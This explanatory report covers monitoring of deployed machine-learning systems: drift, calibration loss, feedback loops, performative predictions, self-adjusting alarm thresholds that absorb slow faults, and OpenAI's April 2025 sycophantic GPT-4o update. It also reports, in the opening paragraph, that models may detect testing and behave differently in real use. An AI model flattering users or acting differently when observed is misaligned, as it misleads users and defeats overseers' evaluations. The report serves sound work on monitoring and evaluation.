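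Rao and colleagues also point out that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. This possibility makes good results on test tasks weaker evidence about live ones. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, and early results are promising, but researchers do not yet know how to build reliable monitors of this kind. Long tasks also cost more to check, so companies may be tempted to check fewer of them.

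### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published the following week, describes what went wrong.

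Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

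The testers' warning lacked most of what an alarm should specify, including a threshold and a rule allowing it to block a release. The favourable user test was also likely to reward sycophancy, the fault that training had introduced, because people often approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

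After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, a more reliable fix that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that it would block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics were good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations and give more weight to hands-on testing. Because this account comes from the company itself, we can't tell from it how strong the early warnings were. Even with a sycophancy evaluation that would catch a repeat of this fault, the first sign of an unfamiliar one may again be a tester's vague impression.

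### Legal duties

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, under a documented monitoring plan. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The listed uses exclude fraud detection, so the duty probably would not apply to the payment company's model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving any medical device.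 The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposed that makers of AI-enabled devices include a plan for monitoring performance after release, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

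## How undetected errors accumulate as conditions change

The parts of a running system depend on one another, so an error that one monitor misses can mislead the next. At the payment company, the chain might run like this:

1. Thieves move to small grocery purchases, and the model's fraud scores for these payments are now too low.
2. The company estimates recall from the scores, so the estimate stays at 80% while the true figure falls.
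3. The company retrains the model on payments that the old model judged honest, which include the missed fraud.
4. A shop's terminal begins to send wrong amounts. The engineers assume that customers' habits are still changing and let the monitor adjust to the odd payments.

Researchers have measured the effect of drift on confidence well. The evidence for the rest of the chain is patchier.

### Drift makes confidence unreliable

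Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, replayed eight years of records from an emergency department in Western Australia. Their model uses what the hospital knows when a patient arrives to predict whether that patient will be admitted. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUC was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so the model still ranked patients well. But its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2% to 4.7%.

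Bed planning would have suffered. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed, and the average error of that forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.4 beds a day. Overestimates and underestimates probably cancel out in the first figure, because chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by about four beds on a typical day.

Retraining every six months cut the ECE to 2.6% and the bed error to 4.0, but the bed error still grew over the years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes carried little weight. A drift alarm on the inputs would have been little help in deciding when to retrain, because the population stability index (PSI) for the patient's main complaint exceeded 0.25 in every quarter but one. An alarm set at that level would have stayed on for almost six years.

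### Unreliable confidence weakens other monitors

For performance estimates that rely on the model's scores, this step is simple arithmetic, as the earlier card-leak example showed.

A review of uncertain decisions can fail in the same way. Suppose analysts recheck every decision the model makes with less than 70% confidence. Those are the 200 flagged payments, so the analysts find the 120 false flags but not the 20 frauds that the model missed. After the move to grocery purchases, the model misses 65 frauds a day, all with 99.8% confidence. The analysts still find 120 errors, but undetected errors have more than tripled while total errors have risen by a third.

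It is mostly an assumption that anomaly detectors get worse when a model's confidence becomes less reliable. There seems to be no published experiment that makes the confidence less reliable and then measures how much worse the detector performs. The effect should also depend on the detector. Errors in class probabilities affect any score computed from them, but a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training example doesn't use those probabilities.

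The closest evidence comes from *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which compares a fixed failure monitor for robots with one that keeps learning after deployment. In one simulated episode, the robot's fingers were worn in a way its camera couldn't see. The fixed monitor's risk score peaked at 0.71, just under its alarm threshold of 0.73, so it never raised an alarm. The updated monitor raised one after 3.5 seconds. The researchers chose this episode to illustrate the mechanism and say it isn't typical. The episode shows that drift can weaken a monitor, but not that poor calibration was the cause.

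Sometimes input monitors don't explain a loss of performance. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. With its threshold fixed, precision fell sharply in the second test period while recall barely changed, and neither the PSI nor the share of empty fields explained the drop. This could happen if fewer customers were leaving. Similarly, if fraud at the payment company halved, its model would still catch 80% of the fraud, but precision would fall from 40% to about 25%.

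### Wrong outputs enter later training data

A model that learns from its own predictions can collapse, as the adaptation experiments described earlier showed. A company that waits for real outcomes avoids that loop, but its actions still determine which outcomes it sees.

Suppose the payment company blocks every flagged payment and records any payment without a dispute as honest. The model catches 80 of 100 frauds, so only the 20 it missed count as fraud in the next training set. Suppose also that each new model trains only on data collected under the previous one, and catches 80% of the fraud labeled there and none of the rest. The number of frauds caught then changes as follows:

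| Model | Fraud labeled in its training data | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 |
| Second | 20 | 16 |
| Third | 84 | 67 |
| Fourth | 33 | 26 |
| Fifth | 74 | 59 |

The second model performs very badly, but its failures supply the labels that the third model needs. Recall swings less with each new model and eventually settles near 44%, so the feedback does lasting damage here, but the error doesn't grow forever. The company can avoid this by leaving blocked payments out of the training data, or by letting through a small random share of them, as described in the section on calibration.

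### Predictions that alter outcomes

Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome or the later data. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack. A model predicts this correctly and alerts their doctors, who give a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients have heart attacks, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two.

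If engineers refit the model to these results, it gives similar patients a risk of 20%, because it has learned from patients whose doctors had already seen an alert. That is below the alert threshold of 30%, so doctors receive no alert and don't treat these patients, and the number of heart attacks goes back up to 40.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this mathematically and calls such a refit "naive model replacement". It also considers adding a new score to the old one instead of replacing it. The argument is theoretical, but the conditions for it exist in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes SPARRA, a risk score used in Scotland. When researchers developed the fourth version, general practitioners could already see scores from the third and might have acted on them.

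A model's measured performance can also improve because the model causes harm. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will probably die even with treatment, and doctors therefore stop treating them. More of them die, so the prediction looks more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses when a model can cause this kind of harm and still discriminate well after deployment. It also notes that worse discrimination may be a sign of benefit, for instance because doctors prevented the deaths that the model predicted. A monitor that tracks only the AUC could therefore miss serious harm and raise an alarm when the model is helping patients.

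One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care doesn't depend on the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs recent data on care without the model. But patients in the hold-out set go without a prediction that might help them. Where a hold-out set isn't feasible, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points to monitoring methods that use conditional measures of performance instead of one overall figure. It also describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method designed to determine whether the model itself caused a drift.

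*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a yes-or-no test of whether predictions change outcomes, which involves intervening on a fixed number of cases. Because the answer can change over time, the paper also describes how to repeat the test as part of monitoring.

### Faults mistaken for drift

Leest and colleagues call the distinction between real failures and harmless changes "inherently ambiguous". A machine learning system is software that models something outside itself, so the same signal can come from a fault in the system or a change in what it models. If foreign payments drop by half, a data feed may have broken or a holiday may have ended. Naveed and colleagues still list separating real shifts from seasonal patterns, batch effects and noise as a research gap, although many of their sources offer ways to detect drift.

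An adapting system can make the wrong choice automatically. The forecasting experiments described earlier provide measured evidence that adaptation can hide a lasting change, although the change they tested was artificial.

### Alarm thresholds that adjust themselves

The monitor can absorb a fault too. Engineers often let an alarm threshold adjust itself so that the false-alarm rate stays constant when conditions change. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out how much evidence of a fault such a monitor can produce. It compares each score s_t with a threshold q_t and then updates the threshold:

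q_{t+1} = q_t + η × (e_t − α)

Here e_t is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and the gain η controls how fast the threshold moves. The rule closely resembles adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a miss rate instead of a threshold. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0475 and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.0025, so it takes 19 steps without an alarm to offset one alarm.

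Adding up the updates over any period gives

number of alarms − expected number = (change in threshold) / η

Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by δ. The threshold eventually settles δ higher than it would have without the fault, so the fault causes δ/η extra alarms in total, give or take one. With η = 0.05 and δ = 1, that is about 20 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 5%, even though the fault is still present.

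A slow fault is even less conspicuous. If scores rise by c at every step, the threshold has to rise equally fast, which takes an extra alarm rate of c/η. A ramp of 0.0005 per step therefore lifts the alarm rate from 5% only to 6%, however far the scores have moved. (This holds as long as c is below η × (1 − α), or 0.0475 here. At or above that speed, the threshold can't keep up and the alarm rate approaches 100%.)

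Suppose the payment company's anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1 and rise by 0.0005 with each payment. After one day, the average score is five standard deviations higher, and the company has had about 600 alarms instead of 500. With a fixed threshold, nearly every payment would be triggering an alarm by then.

Changing the gain doesn't solve the problem:

| Gain η | Extra alarms after a step of 1 | Alarm rate under a ramp of 0.0005 |
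|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.2% |

A low gain preserves more evidence, but it also produces more false alarms after a legitimate change, such as a new group of customers.

Atarmla confirmed the formulas in simulations with a target rate of 10%. Steps of 0.5 to 3 produced exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alarms in every run. In one example, a ramp that reached eight standard deviations never raised the recent alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden step of four standard deviations raised it to 26%. The formulas are exact only for this update rule applied to a single score, and they assume the ordinary noise is independent from step to step.

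Each alarm raises the threshold and makes another alarm less likely, so the number of alarms varies much less than it would if they were independent. This makes the small rise in the alarm rate easier to detect. For normally distributed scores and the settings above, the standard deviation of the count is about three alarms over any long period. The company could detect the ramp at three standard deviations after about 900 payments, but would need about 4,300 if it wrongly treated the alarms as independent.

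In one of Atarmla's simulations, drift added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate. A detector based on the correct variation found the drift in all 40 runs, while one that treated alarms as independent found it in 12%. Neither raised a false alarm in the runs without drift. A company with a self-adjusting monitor should also record how far the threshold has moved, because a large change looks small in the alarm rate alone.

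### Faults that no monitor of the same score can see

The company can know that the scores have moved without knowing why. Suppose it has to tolerate benign drift of up to v per step in either direction, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whatever form that drift takes. A fault that raises the scores by v per step produces the same data as benign drift at that speed, so no monitor of these scores can detect the fault with a probability above 5%, however long it runs.

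Faults that change the scores up to twice as fast as the tolerated drift can also go undetected. If benign drift lowers the scores by v per step while a fault raises them by 2v, the scores rise by v per step, which the monitor has to tolerate. Detection depends on the fault's speed, so even a very large error can go undetected if it builds up slowly enough. The same limit applies to conformal test martingales if they have to keep their false-alarm guarantee under all the tolerated drift.

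This is a worst case. Without benign drift, a fault at speed 2v moves the scores faster than the company tolerates, so a monitor may well detect it. The theorem also applies only to monitors that receive the same scores. True labels, a second sensor or a frozen model can provide the missing evidence, but Atarmla does not establish how many labels would be needed.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a slowly growing error to the velocity readings of simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and three types of detector monitored the prediction errors. The detectors almost never raised an alarm when the added error grew more slowly than a certain rate, but nearly always did when it grew slightly faster than that.

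A fragile one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average when an error grew by 0.05 per step. It fell before any detector raised an alarm, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no added error, so the drift wasn't the only cause of its falls.

Atarmla cites these results as an example of the same mechanism, but Hong's detectors compared the errors with a fixed baseline, so the results don't test self-adjusting thresholds. Hong also reports that none of the detectors caught an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the highest setting of 0.5. The comparison with steady drift is uneven because the wave never exceeded 0.5, while a steady drift at that setting would reach 350 by the end of a full episode.

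### How fast errors could grow

A simple invented model illustrates what feedback could do. Suppose drift adds 0.2 percentage points to the fraud model's error each day. The model also trains on its own predictions, which adds another 2% of the current excess error. If E_t is the excess error after t days, then

E_{t+1} = 1.02 × E_t + 0.2

If the excess error starts at zero, this gives E_t = 10 × (1.02^t − 1). After 60 days the excess is about 22.8 points, compared with 12 without feedback. If a check restores the model to its original accuracy every ten days, the excess never rises above about 2.2 points.

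| Daily feedback | Excess error after 60 days | Highest excess with a check every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| −2% (errors partly correct themselves) | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| None | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 16.3 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| 4% | 47.6 | 2.4 |

The 60-day result depends heavily on the feedback rate, which nobody has measured for a system like this. The benefit of regular checks hardly depends on that rate, because the ten days between checks are too short for feedback to build up. The quality of the checks matters more, since if each one removes only half of the excess, the error settles into a cycle that peaks at 5.6 points.

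The model also assumes that feedback starts immediately, which is plausible if the company trains on its own predictions every day. If it retrains only on disputes that arrive after 60 days, no feedback can occur in the first 60 days, and the excess is 12 points.

Growth can't continue forever either. If the excess error means lost recall, it can't exceed the original 80%, a limit the formula reaches on day 111. With negative feedback, such as customers reporting more errors as errors become more common, the excess levels off at 10 points.

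Drift can also reverse, as it does after a holiday. If it adds 0.2 points a day for 30 days and then removes 0.2 points a day for another 30, the excess returns to zero without feedback, but 6.6 points remain with 2% feedback because the model has been trained on its own errors in the meantime. Errors can offset each other from the start, as when a shift raises the confidence of an underconfident model.

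The company could measure feedback by comparing the learning model's error with that of a frozen copy. In this example, the gap would be only 0.2 points after ten days, too small to distinguish from chance, but almost 11 points after 60 days.

### Measured time courses

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how models age. They tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. They measured ageing as the squared error after the delay divided by the error at the time of training.

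Performance deteriorated in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, which a monitor of average performance could miss. Other models remained accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model trained on the same data stayed stable.

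The 91% figure doesn't predict how many deployed models will fail, a point *High Time for Pathology AI* makes about medical tools. The figure also depends on the choice of data. Of the 32 datasets, 11 are share prices, and a random forest can't predict a price above the highest it saw in training. An abrupt failure doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones, because none of these models learned from its own output.

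In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. The table gives five-year averages for six of their ten retraining schedules.

| Retraining | AUC | Error in daily bed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Every month | 0.844 | 2.7 |
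| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Every year | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Without retraining, the model's bed error rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while its AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. The error didn't grow steadily. The inputs changed little until early 2022, when COVID-19 cases rose sharply in Western Australia, and the forecasts then became much worse. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining with a quarter of the computation. Like the study of the other hospital, this one replayed old records, so the predictions couldn't influence staff or later data.

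Unchanged models also deteriorate in other fields. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports a widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month. *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality* found that the error in predicted product weight at a plastics factory rose from 0.037 to 0.065 and then 0.077 over three successive production periods. Retraining after each detected drift reduced the error.

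Models can deteriorate quickly when adversaries cause the drift. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses generated in later years. Those trained on 2023 data made few errors at first but deteriorated within one or two years. The payment company also faces adversaries, so these results may be a better guide for it than the hospital studies.

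Some models' performance hardly changes over time. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found little difference in performance between 2022 and 2023, with or without retraining. But resistance rates had been fairly stable, and one year is a short test.

The training method affects how quickly a model's performance declines. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared clinical models and reports that performance fell 11.5% over two years for a model trained on a single year of data and 2.6% for one designed to withstand drift. A third method lost only 1.8% over eight years but started with the poorest worst-case performance. *Drift Happens* (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which the features that most improve accuracy in the training period are the first to lose their value. A company that picks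 the model with the best test score may therefore get one whose performance declines quickly.

### Do the harms compound?

The harms from losing two monitors add if losing both does as much harm as the two separate losses combined. Suppose the error rate rises by 3 points when only the drift monitor is missing and by 4 points when only the calibration monitor is missing. If it rises by 7 points when both are missing, the harms add. If it rises by 12, they compound, and if it rises by 5, they overlap.

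Removing one component at a time, as in the ablation studies described earlier, can't distinguish these cases. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which covers a different kind of software, explains that removing either of two components can't reveal that they help only in combination. A full factorial design tests every combination, which requires four versions for two components and 16 for four.

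No published experiment appears to have removed several monitors from a deployed learning system both separately and together. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a system, Drift2Act, that estimates which kind of drift has occurred from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between old and new inputs, the model's uncertainty and its calibration error. Drift2Act requests a small random sample of labels to compute an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system stops predicting and hands cases over, then rolls back or retrains when it can.

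The table shows results on a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late.

| Version | Safety violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 | 62 |
| MMD as the only signal | 3 | 83 |
| No estimate of the kind of drift | 4 | 90 |
| Label requests at a fixed rate | 2 | 76 |
| No forced fallback | 6 | 88 |
| Alarms without any response | 46 | 210 |

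The four partial removals add 15 violations in total, while the version that only raises alarms adds 46. This difference isn't valid evidence of compounding, because only the partial versions can still recalibrate, retrain or roll back. The MMD-only version removes both the uncertainty and calibration monitors, but no version removes just one of them, so the experiment can't show whether those two losses compound.

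Even a clear interaction wouldn't prove that errors cause further errors, because it can also arise when two monitors detect many of the same faults. Suppose each monitor detects 80% of faults, independently. Together they miss 4%, either one alone misses 20%, and with neither the company misses every fault. Removing one monitor therefore adds 16 percentage points to the miss rate, while removing both adds 96, three times the sum of the separate increases.

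The best evidence that errors compound comes from single feedback loops in which a model updates itself. Models that trained on their own predictions collapsed in long tests, and in the forecasting experiments an unnecessary reset made a brief disturbance much more damaging. For a fixed model with several monitors, the longitudinal studies show that errors grow as conditions change, but they don't test whether one missed error makes the next more likely.

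The payment company could investigate this with stored payments whose true labels it knows. It could insert drift and a data fault, separately and together, and replay the payments with every combination of monitors. If it retrained the model during the replay as it would in real use, it could measure how much missed errors damage later versions. The replay wouldn't show how fraudsters react to a new model, because the stored payments are fixed.
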